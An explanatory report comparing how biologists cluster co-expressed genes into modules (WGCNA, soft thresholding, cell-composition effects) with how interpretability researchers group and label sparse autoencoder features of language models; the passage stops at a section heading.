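# What gene co-expression research teaches about grouping and labelling neural network features

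## What are gene modules and groups of model features, and why compare them?

A gene module is a cluster of genes whose activity rises and falls together across many biological samples. Biologists have built such clusters since the late 1990s, when new instruments let them measure thousands of genes at once, and have used them to guess what unstudied genes do. If most members of a module help to build ribosomes, an unstudied member probably does too. More recently, researchers who study the inside of neural networks have begun to do something similar. They break a model's internal activity into many small units called features, sort the features into groups, and name each group, often using a language model to write the name.

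Biologists have studied gene modules for more than twenty-five years, and the approach has proved flawed in some respects. For example, Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) found in *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* that the functional information in gene networks is concentrated in a very few connections and does not extend to the rest. Whether groups of model features have the same weaknesses is largely an open question, since little published work compares the two fields directly.

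### Genes that rise and fall together

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein. Gene expression, the amount of RNA a gene produces in a sample, is the usual measure of how active the gene is. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry nearly the same genes and differ mainly in which ones are active. An expression experiment produces a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, and each row is that gene's profile.

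In *Cluster analysis and display of genome-wide expression patterns* (1998), Eisen, Spellman and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to find order in such a table. They used 2,467 budding yeast genes, all those with a recorded function in the yeast database of the time, and 79 samples from cells that were dividing, forming spores, running out of glucose, or reacting to heat, cold or a chemical shock. Each entry was the logarithm of the ratio of the gene's RNA in the sample to its RNA in a reference sample. For every pair of genes, they computed a correlation, which compares the shapes of two profiles but not their sizes. A standard clustering algorithm then put genes with similar profiles next to each other.

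Expression of one block of 126 genes dropped sharply whenever the yeast came under stress. Of these genes, 112 encode proteins of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, and nearly all the others also help make proteins. Eight genes for histones, the proteins that package DNA, formed a very tight cluster. So did the genes for glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar, although every enzyme in that pathway catalyses a different reaction. The glycolysis genes share a process rather than an activity, and Eisen and colleagues remarked that co-regulation appeared mainly at this broader level.

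The researchers also checked that the clustering procedure had not created the pattern. They shuffled a human data set within its rows, within its columns, and both ways, then clustered it again, and no comparable structure appeared. This is good evidence that the genes' expression really does rise and fall together, but not that the genes share a function. The evidence for shared function was the annotations the researchers found in each cluster.

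The result also holds on far more data. *Digital expression explorer 2* describes a public repository of RNA measurements and groups 7,126 yeast genes into ten clusters using 5,808 data sets. Each cluster had its own biochemical specialities, such as translation or mitochondrial function. But one cluster held 3,634 genes, about half of the total, and a biologist can learn little about a single gene from its membership in a cluster that large.

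### Guilt by association and the Gene Ontology

Biologists often infer that a gene shares the function of the genes it is expressed with, and they call this inference guilt by association. Eisen and colleagues cautiously offered it as a route to "at least provisional attribution of function on a genomic scale". By the time Wolfe, Kohane and Butte published *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks* in 2005, researchers in functional genomics invoked it widely, though nobody was sure how broadly it applied. The reasoning is that genes that consistently show the same expression are probably under common control, because the cell needs them for the same process. *Plant genome and transcriptome annotations* names the ribosome and the complex that makes cellulose as cases where the inference works well. Both are large assemblies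 whose parts are of little use without one another, so they are about the most favourable cases one could choose.

In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012) list what a computer needs to make the inference: candidate genes, a target group of genes already known to have some function, data on which genes are associated, and an algorithm that passes the label from the target group to the candidates. They add that predicting the function of unknown genes is probably the less common use. More often, a researcher has a set of genes from an experiment and takes its coherence in a network as a sign that the set is meaningful. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position when they judge that a feature group "makes sense".

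The target groups usually come from the Gene Ontology (GO), the standard curated catalogue of gene functions. GO describes what a gene makes by its molecular function (such as DNA-binding transcription factor activity), the part of the cell where it acts (such as the mitochondrion), and the larger biological process it contributes to (such as DNA replication). One gene may have many terms, because the same protein can do different things in different places. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms and more than 1.1 million experimentally supported annotations linking them to genes, drawn from over 185,000 publications. The catalogue is incomplete and still changing. Its reviewed annotations cover 84% of human protein-coding genes, and in three years curators added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173. Still, a biologist who finds a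 new module can look up its genes in a record that other people compiled for other purposes.

### Features of a neural network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers in each layer, and in some layers each number is the output of a single artificial neuron. Most neurons are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This can work because only a few of the concepts are present in any one piece of text.

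A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites the model's activity on a token, a vector **x**, as a sum of a few parts:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + f₃(**x**)**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction in the model's activity space, and each f is a non-negative number that gives the strength of that direction on that token. A feature is one direction **d** together with its activation f on each token. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the activations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) explains that, without the penalty, a network this wide could learn to copy its input. The penalty forces all but a few features to stay at zero on any given token.

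Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a version with 4,096 features. Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They produced three sets of features, which researchers call dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

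Training gives a feature an index number but no name. To name it, a researcher collects passages on which the feature is active and looks for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and so is plainly related to mathematics, and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress". A language model now usually reads the passages and writes a short description, called the automatic label. How reliable that label is remains a separate problem.

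### Why features need grouping

One reason to group features is that there are too many to inspect individually. Kim and colleagues put the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and note that studies with manual inspection usually cover around a hundred. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 12 million features were active at least once in their check. Spending one minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would take a person about 100 years. The number of available features also keeps growing. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), Google has released sparse autoencoders for every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters. Searching such collections one feature at a time gives little overview, which is why *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) introduces a browsing tool that arranges features in a hierarchy,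 from broad families down to close neighbours.

The other reason is that a single concept often takes up several features. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 features they found three, one active mostly on letters within base64 text, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes plain text. Another of their dictionaries had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of three dictionaries became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. Anyone who studies or switches off just one of the eleven will miss most of what the model represents about the city.

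There is some direct evidence that groups do better here. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) linked features whose activations rose and fell together over the tokens of a prompt. The resulting groups captured concepts such as a country more fully than single features did. Searching the features' automatic labels for "Spain" would not have found the groups obtained from prompts about Spain, because no feature in those groups had a label that mentioned it.

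Other researchers group features by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) diagrammed how features influence one another on a single prompt, then merged features with related meanings and similar positions in the diagram into "supernodes". This work is slow, and *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to group the features based on their descriptions. On one two-step task, the automated grouping recovered the expected intermediate supernode in 97 of 100 prompts.

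### How the two practices correspond

The parallel is close enough to set out item by item, although no row matches perfectly.

| Gene expression research | Model features | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Feature | A dictionary of another size contains different features |
| Sample | Token or document | Two features can share documents and hardly ever share a token |
| Expression | Activation | A feature is at zero on most tokens; expression varies more by degree |
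| Module | Feature group | Modules come from expression; feature groups may come from activations, directions, labels or effects |
| GO term | Automatic label | A GO term records what a gene's product does; a label usually records what text activates a feature |
| Gene knockout | Ablation (setting a feature to zero) | A knockout lasts for the organism's life; an ablation lasts for one run of the model |

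The comparison is loosest in the row on labels. Describing a feature as "active on text about San Francisco" is like noting that a gene is active in the liver, which leaves open what the gene's product does there. Templeton and colleagues distinguish activity from effect when they discuss a feature that is active on programming errors. They point out that its activations alone show only that it responds to bugs. To learn about its effect, they forced it to a high value on correct code, and the model then produced an error message for a nonexistent fault.

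Research on genes and research on features differ in four general ways that matter throughout this report. First, genes exist whether or not anyone clusters them, while features are products of the analysis. Lindsey and colleagues, who compare features to cells, warn against taking the comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Second, data are far easier to get for features, because collecting activations requires only computation, while a biologist must grow and process every sample. Third, interventions are easier, since zeroing a feature takes a moment and knocking out a gene means producing an altered organism. Fourth, features have no equivalent of the Gene Ontology. Kim and colleagues stress that features come with no ground-truth explanations against which to check a label.

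### Three claims in one label

If a researcher labels a feature group "capital cities", the label could mean that its features are active together, that they represent the same thing, or that they have the same function in the model. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a group when another is false.

Co-activation, which means being active together, is the easiest to measure. Features that share a meaning are not necessarily active together. For example, the base64 features for letters and for digits belong to one concept but are mostly active on different tokens. Training encourages this because each additional active feature adds to the penalty. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that the features produced by a split should overlap little for this reason. Features can also be active together without sharing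 a meaning. The same paper defines a "feature family" as features that tend to be active together, and says they may be aspects of one concept or only neighbouring concepts.

Saying that the features in a group do a common job is a further claim. On a prompt that asks for the capital of China, the model that Deng and colleagues studied gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When they ablated the group for China, the most likely answer became "Madrid", followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". When they instead ablated the group for capital cities, words such as "the" and "China" replaced the names of capitals. Both groups therefore contribute to the answer on this prompt, but in different ways.

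Even features with nearly the same meaning can have different functions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". They found "capital" features that activate "say a capital" features, which in turn push the output towards the name of a capital. A label writer could reasonably call both sets "capitals". Features in a group can also share a function without sharing a topic. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups features by how often they fall into the same supernode across many traced computations, and one of its groups consists of features that detect repeated context, whatever the text is about.

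In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate co-activation as weak evidence that features have a particular role in the model's computation. They give more weight to a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect, and more still if the study also controls for other explanations.

One study tests all three claims in a biological model. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer, a model that processes a cell's genes much as a language model processes words. He grouped the features by co-activation, which gave 141 groups over the model's 18 layers, with themes such as cell division and translation. To test what the features mean, he compared the genes that most strongly activate each one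 with GO and four other databases, a check that nobody can do with a language model. He found that 52% of the features matched at least one entry. To test what the features do, he ablated 50 well-annotated ones. In the median case, the model's output changed 2.36 times as much at genes that fitted the annotation as at other genes. Because he ablated the features one at a time, this result does not show that the members of a group work alike. The model had also learned very little about which genes control which, although it had learned a good deal about which genes go together. When he used data from experiments that had silenced genes in living cells, the features responded specifically to the known targets of only 3 out of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off.

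## How are genes and features sorted into groups?

Researchers need a measure of how similar two genes or features are and a procedure that uses those similarities to form groups. Plain correlation and a standard clustering algorithm were enough for the early yeast data. Biologists now often use weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA), which adds several steps between calculating the correlations and forming the groups. Interpretability researchers have no standard method. Some group features that are active together, others group features with similar directions, and one recent study compares the text around each feature's activations.

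### From correlations to modules

*A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis* (Zhang and Horvath, 2005) set out the core of the method, and *WGCNA* (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008) described a software package for it. The software first uses the expression table to compute the correlation r between the profiles of every pair of genes.

The simplest way to turn correlations into a network is to connect two genes if the size of r, ignoring its sign, exceeds a cut-off such as 0.8. A pair at 0.79 then counts for nothing, while a pair at 0.81 counts as much as one at 0.99. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, point out that researchers have no agreed way to choose the cut-off, although the results often depend on it. Zhang and Horvath's alternative, soft thresholding, keeps every connection but shrinks the weak ones. The strength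 a of a connection is

a = |r|^β

where β is a power of at least 1. With β = 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes about 0.53 and one of 0.5 becomes about 0.016. The first correlation is less than twice the second, but the first connection is 34 times as strong.

In this version, two genes that move in opposite directions count as connected. A researcher who doesn't want this can build a signed network, with a = ((1 + r)/2)^β, in which a correlation of −0.9 gives practically zero. Uncorrelated genes now have a value of 0.5 instead of 0 before the power is applied, so a signed network needs a higher power. With β = 12, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.54, almost the same as before, and a correlation of zero gives 0.0002.

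The software then replaces each connection with the topological overlap of the two genes, which also takes account of the neighbours they share. Xu, Zafirov and colleagues (2020), in *FREEtree*, write the overlap w of genes i and j as

wᵢⱼ = (Σₖ aᵢₖaₖⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / (min(cᵢ, cⱼ) + 1 − aᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all other genes k, and c is a gene's node degree, the total strength of its connections. Suppose two genes correlate at only 0.5 with each other, but each correlates at 0.8 with the same three genes. With β = 6, their direct connection is 0.016 and their overlap is 0.12, about eight times as much. Without any neighbours, their overlap would be 0.016.

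Zhang and Horvath report that weighted topological overlap gives more cohesive modules than unweighted overlap. However, Masuda and colleagues warn that two genes may correlate only because both are linked to a third, and topological overlap strengthens the connection between such pairs. A high overlap is therefore not evidence of a direct link, though this does little harm if the aim is to find genes under common control.

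The next step is hierarchical clustering, with 1 − w as the distance between two genes. The algorithm starts with each gene in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups until all the genes are in one tree. The software then cuts the tree, either at a single height or with a procedure that adapts to the shape of the branches, and each branch it cuts off is a module. Genes outside these branches go into a "grey" module, which is only a list of leftovers.

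Finally, the software summarises each module by its eigengene, the first principal component of the module's expression table. This is an average of the members' profiles, weighted to capture as much of their shared variation as a single profile can. The correlation between a gene's profile and an eigengene measures how well the gene fits that module. The software can compute this correlation for every gene and every module, which also reveals genes that lie between two modules.

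Langfelder and Horvath demonstrated the whole procedure on the livers of female mice, obtaining 18 modules from 3,600 genes. The eigengene of one 409-gene module had a correlation of 0.59 with body weight. Comparing body weight with 18 eigengenes instead of 3,600 genes leaves far fewer opportunities for a chance correlation.

### How biologists choose the power

Zhang and Horvath proposed choosing β so that the network becomes approximately scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of members with degree k is proportional to k^−γ for some constant γ, so most members have few connections and a few have very many. This relationship is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so the software tries a range of values for β and reports how well a line fits for each one, as an R² between 0 and 1.

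A common rule is to take the smallest power with an R² above 0.8. *Frequency and duration of sensory flicker control transcriptional profiles in 5xFAD mice*, a study of mice exposed to flickering light, uses this rule to choose a power of 6. *Comprehensive functional profiling of long non-coding RNAs* uses a stricter cut-off of 0.95 and a power of 7. *Time-Series-Based Co-Expression Network Analysis Reveals Key Regulatory Modules and Hub Genes* uses a power of 20 for wheat under salt stress. In an unsigned network, that power would shrink a correlation of 0.9 to 0.12. Higher powers also leave more genes without a module. *The circadian rhythm*, a study of ageing, describes the choice as a balance between getting a good fit and assigning many genes to modules, and uses a power of 5.

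The criterion assumes that gene networks are scale-free. *Similarities and Differences in Genome-Wide Expression Data of Six Organisms* seemed to support this early on, reporting a power law in every organism, with exponents of about 1.1 to 1.8. But many distributions other than power laws also look roughly straight on logarithmic axes. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied stricter statistical tests to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, society and other fields. Only 4% met the strongest of their five definitions of scale-free, and 49% met none. A log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail but is not scale-free, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases.

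A few biological networks passed the strongest test, so the result does not rule out scale-free gene networks. But in *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, only 6% of the biochemical networks passed a goodness-of-fit test for a power law. The exponents from the six organisms are also below the range of 2 to 3 that Broido and Clauset require for their two strongest categories.

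The usual powers may still produce good modules, even if the theory behind them is wrong. *Neuronal Graphs*, a primer on network methods, notes that some researchers still find the scale-free idea useful. A poor fit can also be a warning sign. Langfelder and Horvath write in their *WGCNA package FAQ* that it often means some samples differ from the rest in a way that affects a great many genes, for example because they come from another tissue. If the researcher wants to keep that difference in the data, the FAQ recommends choosing the power by the number of samples and the type of network instead of by the fit. With more than 40 samples, the power is 6 for an unsigned network and 12 for a signed one.

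In *Identification of trait-associated microRNA modules in liver transcriptome of pig*, the fit to a scale-free network never reached 0.8, so the researchers took a soft-thresholding power of 18 from the documentation, regardless of their network's shape. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with nearby powers and check which modules remain. An interpretability researcher who used soft thresholding would need the same precaution. They would have even less reason to expect a scale-free network, because the number of features and their connections depend on the size of the dictionary.

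### Grouping features that are active together

A feature's activation is zero on most tokens, so researchers often record only whether the feature is active and count how often two features are active in the same place.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by how often they occur together. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features had an activation above 1 anywhere in each block. Two features can share a block this long without being active on the same token, so the counts mainly reflect which features occur in the same kind of document.

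For any two features, let n₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both are active, n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second is, and n₀₀ the number in which neither is. Two of the measures that Li and colleagues tried are

Jaccard = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

phi = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

Jaccard similarity divides n₁₁, the number of blocks with both features, by the number with at least one. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no data, so it is the closest of these measures to the one biologists use. Li and colleagues also tried simple matching, the share of all blocks in which the two features are both present or both absent, and the overlap coefficient, which divides n₁₁ by the number of blocks with the rarer feature. The measures can differ widely, as these invented pairs show for 1,000 blocks.

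| Invented pair | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each active in 20 blocks, 10 of them shared | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Each active in 20 blocks, none shared | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Each active in 800 blocks, 640 shared | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| One active in 20 blocks, all among the other's 400 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Simple matching is nearly useless for rare features. The two features in the second row never occur together but still score 0.96, because both are absent from almost every block. Jaccard similarity leaves out the blocks where both are absent, but it gives 0.67 to the two common features in the third row, which occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. Phi correctly gives that pair zero. The last row could be a feature for one programming language and a feature for code in general, and whether they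 end up in the same group depends largely on the measure.

Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to these scores. This method treats each score as the strength of a connection in a network and tries to divide the network so that connections are strong within groups and weak between them. The researcher sets the number of groups in advance. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer documents such as scientific papers.

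The researchers also tested whether features that are active together have similar directions. They grouped the features again by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two perpendicular ones. Of all the co-occurrence measures, phi produced groups that matched these most closely. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly shuffled groups. That rules out chance, but it does not show that the two groupings are nearly the same, because with thousands of features even a loose match would be many standard deviations above chance. Li and colleagues claim a match only for coarse groups, and knowing that a feature belongs to a group as broad as "code and mathematics" tells us little about that feature.

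### Grouping by direction or by surrounding text

Features can also be grouped by direction alone, without running any text through the model. An early attempt from 2024, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, did this for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups points that lie close together and treats the rest as noise.

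Some of the groups are easy to recognise. One contains 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "West", and another contains eight features for days of the week and the word "Yesterday". A third has 11 features whose automatic labels range from baking times to punctuation, and the researchers concluded that their common theme was cooking. These examples were selected from the small part of the dictionary that formed groups. The algorithm discarded more than 90% of the features in every layer of Gemma as noise, and it grouped about 35% in the best layer of GPT-2 Small. One likely reason is that most directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so dense regions are rare.

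In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) compared features by the text around their activations. They used 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small and about 79,000 tokens of artificial text in 13 styles, including Python code, e-mail headers and Japanese. They turned each feature into a small graph whose nodes were the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations, and linked any two that appeared there together at least three times.

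An adapted version of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method compared the graphs. It gives each node a description, updates it three times using the neighbours' descriptions, and then measures how similar the mix of descriptions is in two graphs. A node's initial description records how often its token occurs with others, not which token it is, so two features can match without sharing any tokens if their graphs have a similar structure. The standard k-means algorithm then divided the features into ten groups.

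To evaluate the groups, the researchers classified each feature by its tokens, for instance as alphabetic (mostly letters) or symbolic (mostly punctuation and digits). The purity of a group is the share of its features that belong to its most common class. Alphabetic purity is the average purity of the groups whose most common class is alphabetic.

| Basis of the groups | Alphabetic purity | Overall purity |
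|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.516 | 0.760 |
| Feature directions | 0.000 | 0.754 |
| Counts of the top tokens | 0.749 | 0.854 |

The contrast between 0.516 and 0.000 is less impressive than it looks, because it reflects a single group. The graphs produced one mainly alphabetic group, in which 83 of 161 features were alphabetic, and grouping by direction produced none. The scores also imply that about three-quarters of the features were symbolic, so putting every feature into a single group would also have given an overall purity of about 0.754. Counting tokens gave better results on both measures, although it had an advantage because the classes come from the same top tokens. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues therefore present the graphs as a complement to token counts, not a replacement.

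### Why two methods can give different groups

Two groupings of the same features may have very little in common. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement between two groupings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree only as much as chance would produce. In the same study, the index was 0.002 between the groups based on graphs and those based on directions.

Grouping features by co-activation can give different groups from grouping them by direction. Suppose a model has one feature for each of the words "lift", "elevator", "flat" and "apartment", and reads four British and four American property listings. "Flat" is active in all the British listings and "lift" in three. "Apartment" is active in all the American listings and "elevator" in three. Suppose also that features for synonyms have similar directions, which is plausible because the rest of the model can treat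 the two words in much the same way. Grouping by co-activation would then put "flat" with "lift", while grouping by direction would put it with "apartment".

| Pair | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| lift, flat | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| elevator, apartment | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| lift, elevator | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| flat, apartment | 0.00 | 0.8 |

Grouping by co-activation gives a British group and an American group, because it sorts features by the kind of text in which they occur. Grouping by direction gives one group for lifts and one for homes, because it sorts features by what they represent. Both results are correct. A researcher who labelled the British group "parts of a building" would have missed that its features are grouped because they occur in British text.

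Two ways of grouping genes can also disagree. The human genes for foetal and adult haemoglobin encode similar oxygen-carrying proteins but are active mainly at different stages of life, so clustering by expression would tend to separate them, while clustering by the proteins they encode would put them together. For features, an easy precaution is to compute both groupings and note which members stay together in both.

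### The choices that decide the outcome

Each method leaves several settings to the researcher, and the two fields handle them differently.

| Choice | Genes, with WGCNA | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Members to include | Researchers often drop genes with low or steady expression | Some studies use only a sample of the dictionary |
| Similarity measure | Correlation, then topological overlap | Co-occurrence, direction or surrounding text |
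| Threshold | The power β | The activation at which a feature counts as active |
| Number of groups | Depends on the tree cut, the minimum size and the merging of similar modules | Set in advance for spectral clustering and k-means; depends on density settings for HDBSCAN |
| Overlap | One module per gene, plus a score for its fit to every module | Usually one group per feature |
| Unassigned members | The grey module | Noise in HDBSCAN; the other methods place every feature |

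Selecting genes or features by a shared property can create a group. Langfelder and Horvath advise against keeping only the genes whose expression differs between two conditions, such as sick and healthy animals. These genes all vary with the condition, so they correlate with one another and form one large module or a few similar ones. Similarly, if researchers select features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then cluster them by co-activation across both kinds of prompt, they should expect one large "harm" group. That group would result from the selection, so it would not show that the model represents harm as a single concept.

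Langfelder and Horvath say that how to estimate the number of clusters is an open question, and that there may be no clusters at all. Studies therefore set different minimum module sizes, such as 50 genes in the flicker study and five in the study of non-coding RNAs. Spectral clustering and k-means return as many groups as the researcher requests, even when the data contain none. For WGCNA, Langfelder and Horvath recommend checking whether the modules remain stable when the analysis changes slightly.

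A single summary score is not enough for such a check. When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues gave the links in their graphs a direction, overall purity barely changed, from 0.757 to 0.754, but the only mainly alphabetic group disappeared.

Overlap between groups matters because a gene or feature can belong to more than one. A feature for Paris would fit with both French cities and capitals, just as one gene may have several GO terms. WGCNA puts each gene in only one module, but its membership scores record how well the gene fits the others. Interpretability researchers could easily do the same by averaging the activations of each group and correlating every feature with each average.

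If a method must place every feature, some groups will contain features that hardly belong there. Allowing it to leave features out makes the groups look cleaner, but they may cover only a small part of the dictionary, as the HDBSCAN result shows. Readers need to know what share of the features was left out to judge a set of attractive examples.

The size of the data also limits how it can be grouped. Comparing every pair of 50,000 genes takes about 1.25 billion comparisons, and doing the same for the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take almost 600 trillion. For large data sets, WGCNA first sorts the genes into rough blocks of, for example, 7,000, looks for modules within each block, and then merges modules with similar eigengenes. Feature dictionaries of that size would need a similar shortcut, which would affect the groups. Two features initially placed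 in different blocks could end up together only if their whole groups merged.

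## Does being active together mean working together?

The activity of two genes can rise and fall together across tissue samples even if neither gene influences the other and nothing controls both. This can happen just because some samples contain more of a cell type in which both genes are very active, which is called the composition effect. Biologists knew about it for years before anyone measured in detail how much co-expression it accounts for. The "British" group of features in the previous section was a small example of the same effect. "Flat" and "lift" were grouped together because both words occur in British listings.

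### How mixed samples create correlations

Much expression data comes from bulk tissue, which means that a laboratory extracts RNA from a whole piece of tissue with all its cell types mixed together. Two pieces of the same organ never contain exactly the same mixture. Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020), in *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, describe the consequence with a simple model. Each gene has a fixed cell-type profile, c, which lists its level in each of k cell types. Each sample has its own proportions, p, of those cell types. The gene's level in the sample is the weighted sum

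x = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₖcₖ

Suppose a tissue sample contains only neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells. Gene A's level is 10 in neurons and 2 in glia, and gene B's is 50 in neurons and 40 in glia. If the share of neurons is p, gene A's level in the sample is 2 + 8p and gene B's is 40 + 10p. Both rise linearly with p, so their correlation is exactly 1 across any set of samples in which p varies. A gene that is more active in glia would have a correlation of −1 with both, and a gene with equal levels in the two cell types would not vary.

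With more cell types the correlations are less extreme, but genes with similar profiles still correlate. They don't have to be marker genes, which are active mainly in one cell type. Gene B, for example, is nearly as active in glia as in neurons. The model leaves out noise and all regulation inside cells, so every correlation it produces comes from the mixture of cell types.

### How much it explains in the brain

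To measure the size of this effect in real data, Farahbod and Pavlidis used 114 samples of human cortex from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), a public collection of tissue data. Nobody had counted the cells in these samples, so the researchers estimated the mixture from marker genes for five cell types. They summarised the markers' levels as seven principal components and used these to predict the level of every other gene by linear regression. The R² of these predictions, which is the share of a gene's variance that its prediction accounts for, had a median of 0.68 and was above 0.85 for a tenth of the genes.

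Seven components from a large set of genes could also pick up other differences between samples, such as tissue quality, so this number needs controls. In data from single nuclei of one type of neuron, where the mixture cannot vary, the same procedure gave a mean R² of only 0.04. Two largely separate sets of markers also predicted each other better than randomly chosen genes did. Under the model, the genes that differ most between cell types should have the highest R², but the correlation between the two was only 0.28. The 0.68 is a rough figure because, as Farahbod and Pavlidis accept, some of the variance could come from regulation that mimics a change in the mixture, and imperfect markers could also make the estimate too low.

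They next linked the 0.5% of gene pairs with the highest correlations and obtained 69 modules of at least 20 genes. Ten modules contained more markers of some cell type than expected by chance, and links inside these ten made up 49% of all links in the network. The most direct evidence comes from a simulation in which the researchers built artificial tissue samples by adding up the RNA of single nuclei, first with constant proportions of each cell type and then with varying ones. The number of links among the same genes rose sharply when the proportions varied.

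This also helps explain why modules so often have a recognisable function, since many functions belong to particular cell types. The mean R² was 0.76 for genes that regulate the plasticity of synapses, and 0.53 for genes that help assemble part of the RNA-splicing machinery, which every cell needs. A module of neuron genes will therefore be rich in synapse terms, and "synapse" will be a correct label for it, but the label may mean little more than that these genes are active in neurons.

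The mix of cell types in a sample can hide co-expression as well as create it. Farahbod and Pavlidis combined 64 networks, each from one type of neuron, and kept the links that appeared in at least ten. The remaining 464 genes formed two clearly separate clusters, one for neuronal functions and one for the housekeeping functions that keep any cell alive. In the bulk data, the clusters were not clearly separate, and the housekeeping genes were linked less densely to each other than to the neuronal genes.

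### Fat tissue, and comparisons between tissues

The pattern also appears outside the brain. The same regression gave a median R² between 0.43 and 0.78 in three sets of blood samples. In *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits* (2019), Glastonbury, Couto Alves and colleagues estimated the proportions of four cell types in fat biopsies from 766 female twins. Of the 13 modules they found with WGCNA, 11 correlated with the proportion of at least one cell type. With this many samples, a correlation of about 0.1 passes their significance threshold, so cell composition may not be the main cause of all 11. The evidence is clearest for one module, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the proportion of macrophages, a type of immune cell, and was enriched for genes with immune functions.

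A change in two genes' mean expression can make them correlate in one tissue but not in another, even if the cell has not "rewired" their regulation. *Differential coexpression in human tissues* (Farahbod and Pavlidis, 2018) examined this with 53 data sets from five tissues. Between 3% and 32% of each tissue's links were specific to it, but changes in the genes' mean expression substantially explained up to 75% of these differences. In the extreme case, a gene is silent in one tissue and so cannot correlate with anything there. Links that changed without a shift in mean expression were rare, and only 25% of them reappeared in GTEx data, compared with 52% of all tissue-specific links.

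The same caution should apply when comparing a model's feature groups before and after further training. If training makes a feature rarer, its measured co-activation with other features can change even if the model still uses them in the same way. This is an inference from the gene results, and no experiment on features has shown it.

### Is composition a nuisance or a finding?

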